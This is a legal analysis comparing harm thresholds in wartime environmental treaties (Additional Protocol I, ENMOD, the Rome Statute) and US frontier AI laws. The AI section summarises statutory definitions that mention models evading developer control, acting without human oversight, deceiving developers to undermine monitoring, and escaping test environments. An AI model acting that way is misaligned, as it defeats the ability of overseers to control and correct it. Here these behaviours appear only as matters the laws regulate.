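Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute uses the same three criteria as the Protocol but adds that the attacker must launch the attack intentionally and "in the knowledge" that it will cause the damage. The damage must also be "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". Millar (2025) notes in *Has the ICC just advanced accountability for wartime environmental damage?* that the Statute, like the Protocol, does not define the three criteria, and that no court has yet interpreted them in such a case.

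| | Protocol, Article 35(3) | Protocol, Article 55(1) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Widespread, long-term and severe | Widespread, long-term and severe | Widespread, long-term and severe |
| Harm to people | Not required | Must threaten the population's health or survival | Not required |
| State of mind | Damage intended or foreseeable | Damage intended or foreseeable | Attacker knows the damage will follow |
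| Military advantage | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Damage must clearly exceed it |
| Who answers for a breach | The state | The state | The individual |

Suppose a commander destroys a chemical plant when any competent adviser would have predicted serious pollution over 1,000 square kilometres for 30 years. The attack breaks the Protocol however important the plant was. To convict the commander under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander knew this would happen and that the damage clearly outweighed the plant's military value. The commander might therefore escape conviction if they never asked for advice or if the plant was vital.

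The clause also lists harms as alternatives, covering attacks that knowingly cause clearly excessive civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or environmental damage that meets the three criteria. An attack can therefore be a war crime because of the people it kills or the houses it destroys, so prosecutors have little reason to take on the harder task of proving the three environmental criteria.

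Nobody has faced charges under the environmental part of the clause, and the Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thinks the high bar is the likely reason. Two ICC cases concern related conduct. The court charged Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir with furthering a genocidal policy by means that included poisoning wells, but the case has not reached trial. It has also issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. Those warrants are secret, so it is unclear whether they mention environmental damage.

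The three criteria are probably only part of the explanation. The clause applies only to wars between states, and the court depends on governments to let investigators in. *From Policy to Practice* (Sarliève and Martini, 2026) describes further obstacles that would remain under a lower threshold. Environmental harm can unfold over decades and across several countries, and lawyers have no tested way of proving criminal intent in such cases.

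The *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage through the Rome Statute*, published by the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on 4 December 2025, leaves the threshold unchanged and creates no new crimes. It covers any crime under the Statute that causes serious environmental damage or is committed by means of it. Starving civilians is a war crime, for example, and an army might do it by ruining their farmland. In a civil war, prosecutors could treat contaminating land as destroying an adversary's property without military necessity, which is also a war crime.

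The policy also commits prosecutors to using satellite images, environmental sampling and scientific modelling. Millar expects this to help them show that damage was foreseeable, but considers charges under the environmental clause "highly unlikely" because the threshold is cumulative, undefined and extraordinarily high. Prosecutors are more likely to address environmental harm through the other crimes, as the Pentagon did when it relied on the rule on enemy property.

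### The dispute over the high bar

Defenders of the high bar can point out that it made the rule acceptable to armed forces. The US Joint Chiefs concluded in 1977 that the environmental articles were "not expected to have any significant military impact". In 1985 they were more hesitant, because they worried that sinking an oil tanker or a ship carrying hazardous chemicals might be expected to cause damage on the prohibited scale. They recommended that the United States opt out of the words "or may be expected", so that the ban would cover only intended damage, not incidental damage, but they did not propose changing the three criteria. Subject to conditions like this, they still found the articles militarily acceptable.

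The US government nevertheless decided in 1987 not to ratify the Protocol, which now has well over 160 parties. President Reagan called the Protocol as a whole "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", and a State Department lawyer described its environmental articles as "too broad and ambiguous". The United States still takes this view, and holds that a method of warfare that affects the environment is unlawful only if the harm is clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Critics of the Protocol's threshold, by contrast, consider it almost impossible to reach.

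Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the 2023 article on the US position, has objected to the ban for a different reason. Suppose an army can attack through an empty but ecologically fragile region or through a populated one. If the first route would cause damage that meets all three criteria, Article 35(3) forbids it, and the army may have to take the second and risk killing more civilians. The ban allows no balancing, so the army cannot justify the first route by saying it was trying to save lives.

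Schmitt argues against the absolute ban, but the argument also supports keeping the threshold high. If any one criterion were enough, armies would face this choice far more often, sometimes over damage that was widespread but mild. The argument is much weaker against a lower threshold combined with a proportionality test, because a commander could then weigh the civilian lives that the empty route would save.

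Governments also disagree about whether the rule binds states that have not joined the Protocol. The ICRC says it does, as customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Part of its evidence is that states have refrained from causing damage on this scale. Biggerstaff and Schmitt reply that restraint counts only when it is deliberate, and they find little evidence that any state has called off an operation because of the rule. They also note that Canada and France, both parties to the Protocol, deny that its environmental articles are customary law. Biggerstaff and Schmitt would personally welcome more protective US interpretations but consider the US legal position reasonable.

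Their evidence also supports critics of the high threshold. If no state has changed its plans because of the rule, the rule has probably prevented very little damage. UNEP's 2009 report calls the threshold "high, uncertain and imprecise" and expresses doubt that the two articles offer much protection in practice. Experts cited by Diakonia also find the rules highly restrictive and unclear. But the threshold's height and its vagueness are separate faults. Negotiators could have kept "and" while agreeing on what each criterion meant, as ENMOD's drafters agreed on the meaning of theirs.

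In its non-binding 2020 guidelines for armed forces, the ICRC tried to make the three criteria less vague. The commentary interprets "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, the same figure as ENMOD's. It places "long-term" somewhere between temporary damage and damage that lasts for years, possibly ten to thirty. "Severe" covers large-scale disruption of an ecosystem or large-scale harm to a population's health or survival, and generally excludes the normal effects of troop movements and artillery fire. These readings would have made the case against Iraq somewhat easier because they do not require the damage to last decades.

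Wiheba suggests that scientific progress could also widen the rule without a change to its text. The negotiators knew much less than scientists do now about how damage spreads through an ecosystem and accumulates over time. As such effects become easier to predict, an army "may be expected" to foresee more of them. Wiheba leaves it to governments to decide how far to widen the rule in this way, and also raises the question of whether the rules would be adequate even if every army obeyed them.

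Rule 2 of the ICRC's guidelines repeats the Protocol's absolute ban, with all three criteria still joined by "and". Other rules in the guidelines apply to much smaller amounts of damage. An army may not attack any part of the environment unless it is a military objective, and may not destroy any part of it unless military necessity imperatively requires this. It must take feasible precautions to limit incidental damage, and may not launch an attack if that damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. UNEP thought the existing rules protecting civilian property could be a more effective basis for protecting the environment than the two articles written for that purpose.

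How well these other rules fill the gap depends on whether they cover places people do not use. The United States and Israel hold that a part of the environment is a civilian object only in certain circumstances. For Israel, this means that civilians rely on it for their health or survival. Israel says it knows of no state that would count damage to bushes, rocks or soil around a remote military base when deciding whether an attack was proportionate. The ICRC treats every part of the environment as civilian unless it has become a military objective.

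Suppose an attack on such a base would ruin 50 square kilometres of uninhabited desert for 30 years. The Protocol's ban would not apply, because the area is too small to count as widespread on the ICRC's reading. The commander would still have to weigh the damage against the value of the base under the ICRC's approach, but would not have to consider it under Israel's.

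## ENMOD, where one criterion is enough but other conditions must also hold

ENMOD requires much less damage than Additional Protocol I, because its thresholds are lower and meeting any one of them is enough, but it covers a much narrower range of conduct. An army that ruins the environment as a side effect of ordinary fighting does not violate ENMOD, however bad the damage. No government has ever brought a formal complaint under the treaty.

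### The text and its cut-offs

Under Article I, each party agrees not to make military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and serve to destroy, damage or injure another party. Parties also agree not to help or encourage anyone else to do so.

Article I does not define its three criteria. The cut-offs come from the Understandings, a set of agreed interpretations that the negotiating committee sent to the UN General Assembly with the draft in 1976. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reprints them beside Argentina's declaration that it would read the three terms as the Understandings define them. Argentina had rejected the draft of Article I in 1976 but joined in 1987 after making this declaration. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment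 during Peacetime and War*, notes that Turkey asked for clearer definitions when it signed, reserved the right to interpret the terms itself and did not ratify.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Several hundred square kilometres | Undefined; the ICRC suggests several hundred square kilometres |
| Duration | A period of months, or about a season | Undefined; usually read as ten years or more, or as decades |
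| Severity | Serious or significant disruption or harm to people, to natural or economic resources, or to other assets | Undefined; the ICRC suggests large-scale disruption of an ecosystem or large-scale harm to a population |
| Criteria required | Any one | All three |

ENMOD and the Protocol differ most on duration. A season is about three months, so even the ten-year reading of the Protocol requires damage to last 40 times as long. Lawyers cannot simply apply ENMOD's definitions to the Protocol, because the committee recorded that it intended them "exclusively for this Convention".

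The threshold for severity fell during the negotiations. In April 1976 the US delegate suggested that "severe" should mean very serious disruption of the environment that causes very serious damage to people or property. The agreed version requires only "serious or significant" harm, and harm to economic resources counts. Jarose (2024), in *A Sleeping Giant*, concludes that ENMOD could protect a timber forest or a mineral deposit even if no civilians depend on it directly.

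### A threshold meant to keep some weapons legal

Between 1966 and 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping to prolong the monsoon and flood enemy supply routes. Newspapers exposed the programme, and in 1973 the US Senate called for a treaty against any use of the environment as a weapon. The government then had to decide how much to give up.

In August 1974, *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* gave Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, three options for US policy: no limits, a ban on techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", or a ban on all hostile use. The Defense Department wanted the partial ban, which Guhin described as "essentially preserving tactical uses of fog and precipitation modification". The State Department and the arms control agency wanted the complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff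 preferred no limits, but Kissinger told President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the chiefs could accept the Defense Department's wording because it would do "no serious damage to our military posture".

Verification was another reason for a minimum scale. Officials thought other countries could check a ban on large effects reasonably well but might never detect a patch of artificial fog on a battlefield.

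The officials knew they were offering little. The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* records Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department telling colleagues that the United States lacked the technology for most of what the middle option would ban. In a second memorandum with the same title, Kissinger warned President Ford that critics might accuse the government of proposing to ban everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". Ford approved the approach. By then the Defense Department was using the phrase "long-lasting, widespread, or severe", and Jarose traces the wording of Article I to it.

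When criteria are joined by "or", a technique stays legal only if its effects are small, brief and mild, such as fog over one valley for one morning. In December 1976 the Dutch delegate, van der Zee, told a UN committee that he had looked for hostile uses the treaty would still allow. He found "really very little left", because one criterion was enough. His only examples were making or clearing fog, diverting a creek near a border and similar small acts.

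Rainmaking is less clearly exempt than fog. A campaign that prolonged the monsoon across several hundred square kilometres would meet the threshold for extent, and perhaps the one for duration. Vöneky thinks the treaty covers cloud seeding like that in Vietnam. The Defense Department may therefore have given up more than it meant to.

### Four further conditions, all of them required

Vöneky attributes ENMOD's use of "or" to the treaty's narrow scope. Unlike the Protocol, ENMOD covers only the misuse of a modified environment as a weapon, which already excludes most of what armies do.

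Let M mean that a state deliberately manipulates a natural process, H that its purpose is hostile, D that damage results, and P that the victim is another party to the treaty. With W, L and S as before, the ban applies when

M ∧ H ∧ D ∧ P ∧ (W ∨ L ∨ S)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that incidents meet each of the three harm criteria independently 20% of the time, and each of the four side conditions holds independently 30% of the time. The part in brackets is true for 48.8% of incidents, but the whole rule applies to only 0.488 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.4%. That is half the rate of a rule that requires all three harm criteria and has no side conditions. These invented percentages illustrate how a few side conditions can cancel the broadening effect of "or".

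The requirement of deliberate manipulation excludes most of the damage that wars do to the environment. If shells aimed at an enemy base burn 500 square kilometres of forest that then takes years to recover, the fire is a side effect and ENMOD does not apply. The US delegate told the negotiating committee that the treaty did not cover bomb craters, the traces left by moving troops or vehicle exhaust. The damage itself does not have to be intended, however. Vöneky and Jarose both read the text to mean that a state breaks the treaty if it seeds clouds to make a road muddy and unexpectedly floods a province.

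Some lawyers add that the altered environment must itself cause the damage, as a tsunami does. Vöneky reports that most scholars therefore exclude the burning of oil wells, which destroys man-made installations. Vöneky also sees a similar argument for excluding mere pollution of air or water.

The purpose must also be hostile, because Article III allows peaceful uses. Suppose a government sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool its own territory, and the rains then fail in a neighbouring country for a season. The harm could reach all three cut-offs, but ENMOD would not cover it if the purpose was peaceful. Negotiators did not define "peaceful". Vöneky argues that a government's claim to have a peaceful purpose cannot be enough, and that a state breaks the treaty if its conduct has no plausible peaceful explanation and it cannot prove that its purpose was peaceful. Research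 that could serve both peaceful and hostile purposes stays legal as long as one peaceful use is plausible.

Jarose reads the treaty as requiring actual damage. On this view, an army that tries to set off a tsunami and fails has not broken the ban, whereas the Protocol also covers damage that an army intends or should expect. Vöneky disagrees, arguing that a promise "not to engage" in hostile use rules out attempts, and even developing such techniques for hostile purposes.

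ENMOD applies only when attacker and victim are both parties. It has 78 parties out of roughly 195 states, so it covers only about one in six possible pairs of attacker and victim (78 × 77 out of 195 × 194). China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all belong, so the pairs it covers are more important than average. The ban does not cover damage to the high seas or outer space that harms no other party, and it would not cover a government that poisoned a rebel province of its own country. Some negotiators wanted to protect every state, but the majority thought outsiders would then have no incentive to join.

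### A complaint procedure that nobody has used

A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, and Vöneky calls ENMOD toothless against the four that are parties to it.

Any party can also ask for a Consultative Committee of Experts, which can establish facts but cannot rule on whether a state broke the treaty. By 2020 nobody had convened one. The treaty also gives no party the right to inspect another's facilities without its consent. A secret programme like the American rainmaking could therefore continue until somebody leaked it.

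Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), legal advisers at the ICRC, confirm in *ENMOD* that the treaty has never led to a formal complaint or a lawsuit. They count only nine new parties in the past 20 years. The page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 48 signatories, 16 of which have not ratified the treaty.

The parties have held two review conferences. Thirty-four of the 43 parties attended the first, in 1984, but they did not agree on what counts as an environmental modification technique. In 1992, after the Gulf War, 32 of 55 attended the second. Their one firm conclusion was that hostile use of herbicides breaks the treaty if it upsets the ecological balance of a region, reaches the harm threshold and damages another party. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference.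 The ICRC records that fewer than the ten needed to convene one said yes.

The treaty may still have had some influence. Australia's guide for reviewing new weapons includes a check against ENMOD, and Uruguayan law makes breaches a war crime. Jarose's *ENMOD* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes international law as largely an honour system. A clear rule gives other governments grounds for protest, and a state that cares about its reputation may comply even if the Security Council would never act.

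### The "toothless tiger" and the list of examples

Many lawyers believe that ENMOD bans only techniques that nobody is able to use. Emily Crawford, an international lawyer, called it a "toothless tiger" in 2019. The evidence for this view is mostly a list of examples in the Understandings, which includes earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones and changes to ocean currents and the ozone layer. If a technique has to produce effects as large as these, the low cut-offs for area and duration have little effect on what the treaty bans.

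Jarose argues in a 2024 article in the *American Journal of International Law* that lawyers have misread the list. The US delegate explained during the negotiations that the listed phenomena would always reach the harm threshold. A hostile technique that caused one of them would therefore break the treaty, while smaller effects had to be tested against the three criteria. Sweden's delegate warned at the time that the examples made the threshold look higher than it was.

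Jarose also traces how the treaty's poor reputation spread. In 1982, Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat who wanted a ban with no harm threshold, criticised the examples as far-fetched. Richard Falk repeated the criticism in 1989, citing only Goldblat. A 1993 article relied on Falk, and a 2004 article relied on the 1993 one.

Jarose is clearly right about the list. The committee wrote that the examples were "not exhaustive" and that other phenomena would count if they met the criteria in Article I. It is harder to say whether simple methods, such as burning a forest or breaching a dam, manipulate "natural processes". Several documents from the negotiations suggest that they do. A Soviet draft of 1974 listed flooding land and burning vegetation, and a Canadian paper of 1975 included diverting rivers. The parties also accepted in 1992 that the treaty covers spraying herbicide, which is no more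 advanced than crop dusting.

There is also evidence for the narrower reading. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the United States set out to ban only futuristic techniques. The final text omits the simple examples in the Soviet draft. At the 1992 conference, the parties could agree on only one simple method, herbicides. Canada's delegate complained that some governments applied ENMOD to herbicides while regarding it as a treaty about exotic technology that did not yet exist. Jarose finds that position absurd, and it is hard to defend. But a state accused of burning a forest could point out that the parties have never agreed to include burning.

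### The Kakhovka dam under both treaties

The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. Wang (2025), in *Water Protection in Armed Conflict and the U.N. Watercourses Convention*, calls the result a significant ecological and humanitarian crisis with effects across borders. Jarose argues that Russia probably violated ENMOD if it destroyed the dam intentionally.

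| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I, Article 35(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Reached | Reached, on the ICRC's figure |
| Severity | Reached | Probably reached |
| Duration | Probably reached | Not shown |
| Harm threshold | Met | Not shown to be met |
| Main difficulty | Whether Russia meant to cause the flood, and whether breaching a dam manipulates a natural process | Whether an attacker should have expected damage lasting ten years or more |

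Jarose puts the extent at 7,300 square kilometres but gives no source and does not explain how much of that area was under water. This matters little, because even a tenth of the area would still be several hundred square kilometres. Jarose has weaker evidence on duration, relying on a 2023 paper that predicted "long-term consequences for marine ecosystems" from the oil and toxic metals that the water carried into the Black Sea. Under ENMOD, Ukraine would not need to prove long-term effects, since the damage had already met the threshold on extent and severity.

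The other conditions are harder to satisfy. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, and the damage is beyond dispute. If Russia blew up the dam as an act of war, the purpose was hostile. But Ukraine would also have to show that Russia meant to release the water. If Russia meant only to destroy the road across the dam, the flood was a side effect, and if the dam failed through neglect, there was no deliberate manipulation.

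Russia could also argue that a dam is a man-made installation, like an oil well. The argument is weaker for a dam, because the flood did most of the harm and a river's flow is a natural process. South Korea declared when it joined ENMOD that deliberately changing the natural state of rivers is an environmental modification technique. Not all other parties have taken that position.

The Protocol's environmental ban has no such requirement about natural processes, and it covers side effects that an army should have expected. The case under the Protocol is still unproved, however, because the damage must be long-term. That might mean 20 or 30 years, and a paper published in the year of the collapse can only forecast how the Black Sea will look in ten years.

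The Protocol also has a rule on dams, Article 56, which does not use the three environmental criteria. Jarose considers the destruction of the Kakhovka dam a seemingly clear violation of that rule, although the article has exceptions for some dams that directly support military operations. A prosecutor or court would probably find Article 56 easier to use than Article 35(3), much as the Pentagon found the rule on enemy property easier to use against Iraq.

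Mahmutovic (2025) draws a different conclusion from the same dam case, criticising both treaties' thresholds as restrictive and proposing amendments. The Protocol's duration criterion supports that criticism. But lowering ENMOD's harm threshold would not help Ukraine prove what Russia intended, and Russia could still veto any action by the Security Council.

### Three possible causes of disuse

Governments have rarely applied either treaty, although one joins its criteria with "and" and the other with "or". This doesn't show that the joining word makes no difference, because the treaties also have different cut-offs and side conditions, and any of the three could explain why governments rarely applied a treaty.

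These differences are also connected. If Vöneky is right, drafters could accept "or" in ENMOD because its scope was already narrow. The Protocol's negotiators chose "and" for a ban that covered all methods of warfare. The rule that used "or" was therefore likely to be the one with tighter side conditions.

A more useful comparison keeps the facts of a case fixed and changes one feature of the rule at a time. The table does this for the three best-known cases. One of the two middle columns changes only the word that joins the Protocol's criteria, and the other changes only the cut-offs.

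| Case | Protocol as written | Protocol with "or" | Protocol with "and" but ENMOD's cut-offs | ENMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | Duration doubtful | Met | Probably met | Excluded, as Iraq was not a party |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Extent not reached | Possibly met, on severity | Not met | Excluded, as the pollution was a side effect |
| Kakhovka, 2023 | Duration not shown | Met | Probably met | Depends on intent and on the meaning of "natural processes" |

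For Kuwait and Kakhovka, either replacing the Protocol's "and" with "or" or shortening its duration cut-off to ENMOD's would probably have been enough to bring the damage within the ban. The two features were an obstacle only in combination, because "and" made it compulsory to meet the very long cut-off, so neither can be singled out as the real cause. In Yugoslavia, the polluted area was too small even for ENMOD's cut-offs, so only replacing "and" with "or" could have brought the damage within the ban.

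The same method shows that the obstacles in these cases were ENMOD's side conditions, and at Kakhovka also the veto, rather than its harm threshold. The damage in Kuwait and at Kakhovka would probably reach all three of the threshold's cut-offs, so it would meet the threshold even if the criteria were joined by "and".

The evidence is not enough to determine how much each of the three causes contributes in general. There are only two treaties, and neither combines "or" with broad scope, or "and" with low cut-offs. The three cases are not a representative sample, since lawyers discuss them because the damage was so conspicuous. Nobody has counted all the wartime incidents that might have come under each treaty, so there are no rates of use to compare.

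Disuse is also weak evidence that a threshold was badly drafted. A ban may produce no complaints because armies obey it or because they never wanted to do what it forbids. Kissinger told Ford in 1974 that most of the techniques the United States was offering to give up were only theoretical and would have limited military use at best, even if developed.

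## How laws in the United States and the European Union define catastrophic AI harm

Like ENMOD, American laws on frontier AI list several amounts of harm, any one of which is enough, but they also require other conditions that must all be met. The main definition in the European Union's AI Act gives no number of deaths or size of loss, so developers and regulators have to judge which risks are big enough.

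### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), combines the figures of 50 people and $1 billion with several other conditions. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
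- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Let F mean that the risk is foreseeable and material, K that the developer's work would materially contribute to the harm, V that there would be more than 50 victims, B that property losses would exceed $1 billion, and I that the harm would come from a single incident. C₁, C₂ and C₃ stand for the three kinds of conduct. Leaving aside the law's three exclusions, the definition is:

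F ∧ K ∧ (V ∨ B) ∧ I ∧ (C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ C₃)

This threshold is mixed because all five parts of the formula must hold, but the two amounts of harm are alternatives, as are the three kinds of conduct.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that involves both a listed kind of conduct and a listed amount of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead puts the amounts of harm and the three kinds of conduct in one list joined by "or". On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only three people. The same summary gives the cut-off as 50 or more people, whereas the law requires more than 50.

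Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries are enough to meet it. Property damage counts toward a separate threshold. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore meet neither, although most people would think it worse than one that met the property threshold by destroying $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody.

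The conduct requirement excludes some very large harms. Suppose a water company's engineers ask a model how much of a chemical to add to the supply, follow its mistaken answer and kill 400 people. The death toll is eight times the cut-off and comes from one incident, but the model did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime or escape control. The risk of such an accident is therefore not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

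Human supervision can also exclude a deliberate attack from the definition. A gang might use a model to write attack code, check every step and then wreck $3 billion of equipment at power stations. This attack would not count, because the model acted under human oversight and California's list does not include expert help with a cyber weapon. It would count if the gang had left the model to run the attack alone.

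### The words "a single incident"

SB 53 does not define "incident", and its grammar leaves some doubt about what the phrase "arising from a single incident" applies to. The definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced in the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, has no comma between "property" and that phrase. Lawyers sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the nearest item before it. If they did so here, property losses would have to come from one incident, but deaths could accumulate over many incidents.

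That reading is implausible because the list of conduct depends on the words "single incident". If those words applied only to property damage, a risk to 51 people would count whatever the model did, and the list would restrict only financial harm. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that. The federal FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that copies much of the definition, has a comma before "arising", which makes it clearer that the phrase applies to both kinds of harm.

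Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is harder. Suppose a model with no human oversight releases a computer worm that hits 300 firms over two weeks and costs each $4 million in lost property. The total of $1.2 billion exceeds the cut-off if the worm counts as one incident, but each loss is far below it if every break-in counts separately. The clause also excludes harm that builds up gradually from many small events.

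The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, defined catastrophic risk without requiring that the harm come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act restored that requirement the following month.

### What California developers have to report

SB 53 has a second harm threshold, the "critical safety incident", which determines when a developer must report to the state. Any one of four events is enough:

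- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

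The first and third events require only one injured person, and the injury need not be serious. The fourth requires no injury, but it has several conditions joined by "and". A model that lied to its developer during ordinary use would trigger a report only if it lied to undermine controls and its behaviour also showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

The second event is ambiguous. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain it after 40 deaths. On one reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised, because the danger that made it catastrophic has caused harm. On the other, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. The developer would have no duty to report on the second reading, since nobody stole the weights and the model stayed under control.

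The usual 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Vague terms make such deadlines hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

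### Compute, revenue and spending

The compute test in SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross 10²⁶ operations by improving an existing model. The revenue test combines the revenue of the developer and its affiliates. Late amendments raised the revenue cut-off from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so this change exempted some developers regardless of how much compute they used.

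The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by spending as well as revenue, because revenue is a poor guide to danger when investors fund a laboratory that sells little. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

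Although FRONTIER requires an additional condition, it counts some developers as large that SB 53 does not, because its revenue cut-off is much lower. A laboratory that earned $60 million in three years and spent $3 billion would be large under FRONTIER but not under SB 53. A company that earned $600 million a year from other products and spent $300 million on AI over three years would be large only under SB 53. Both examples assume the developer has passed the compute test.

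FRONTIER's cut-offs could also become outdated, because a Commerce Department official could raise them by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute cut-off, since a dangerous model would then need fewer operations.

### New York's law and California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* set its harm threshold by listing four "critical harms", any one of which was enough:

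- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and in a way that would be a serious crime for a human
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

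The bill required that a covered model had caused or materially enabled the harm. It did not specify a number for "mass casualties". It applied when a model gave precise instructions for a cyberattack, so close human supervision would not have excluded the attack on the power stations. It also referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which would have avoided much of the dispute over the worm. The last item on its list, which has no equivalent in SB 53, allowed for disasters that the drafters had not imagined.

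The original definition of critical harm in New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If another human caused the harm, the developer's activities counted only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the human's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means.

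Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The two states now use the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

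The change lowered New York's casualty cut-off from 100 to 51 and replaced the special conditions for harm caused by another human with California's "materially contribute" wording. It also required the harm to come from a single incident, which makes the threshold harder to meet. A series of small poisonings that injured 120 people might have met the original threshold, while one explosion that injured 60 people meets only the new one, assuming that the model's conduct qualifies in both cases.

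New York's list of reportable incidents also follows California's. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

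The RAISE Act's original coverage threshold was also conjunctive. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. SB 1047 used the same pair. New York's final version adopts California's test for models, which has no cost requirement. This change matters more as computing becomes cheaper, since a developer might pass 10²⁶ operations for well under $100 million.

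### The federal proposals

The July text of the FRONTIER Act keeps California's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and its single-incident requirement. It covers a wider range of conduct, adding help with cyber weapons to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The help does not have to be "expert-level", but it must be "not publicly available". The gang that closely supervised its model would therefore probably fall under the federal definition if the model gave it something it could not have found elsewhere.

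FRONTIER also requires reports of events that have hurt nobody.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
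| Deception that undermines the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, interprets "loss of control" as including any case in which a model breaks out of its testing environment. It welcomes how much the government would learn but complains that officials could "still only act on large events". According to BillTrack50's summary, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". These orders could also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

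The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" describe the risk, and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. The Secretary could therefore argue that any catastrophic risk a model already poses is imminent. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless, and that a court should require the disaster itself to be close.

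The bill sets a different kind of threshold for independent organisations that assess very large developers. They must check that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is closer to the Rome Statute's comparison of harm with military advantage than to a fixed cut-off. A model with great medical promise could pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

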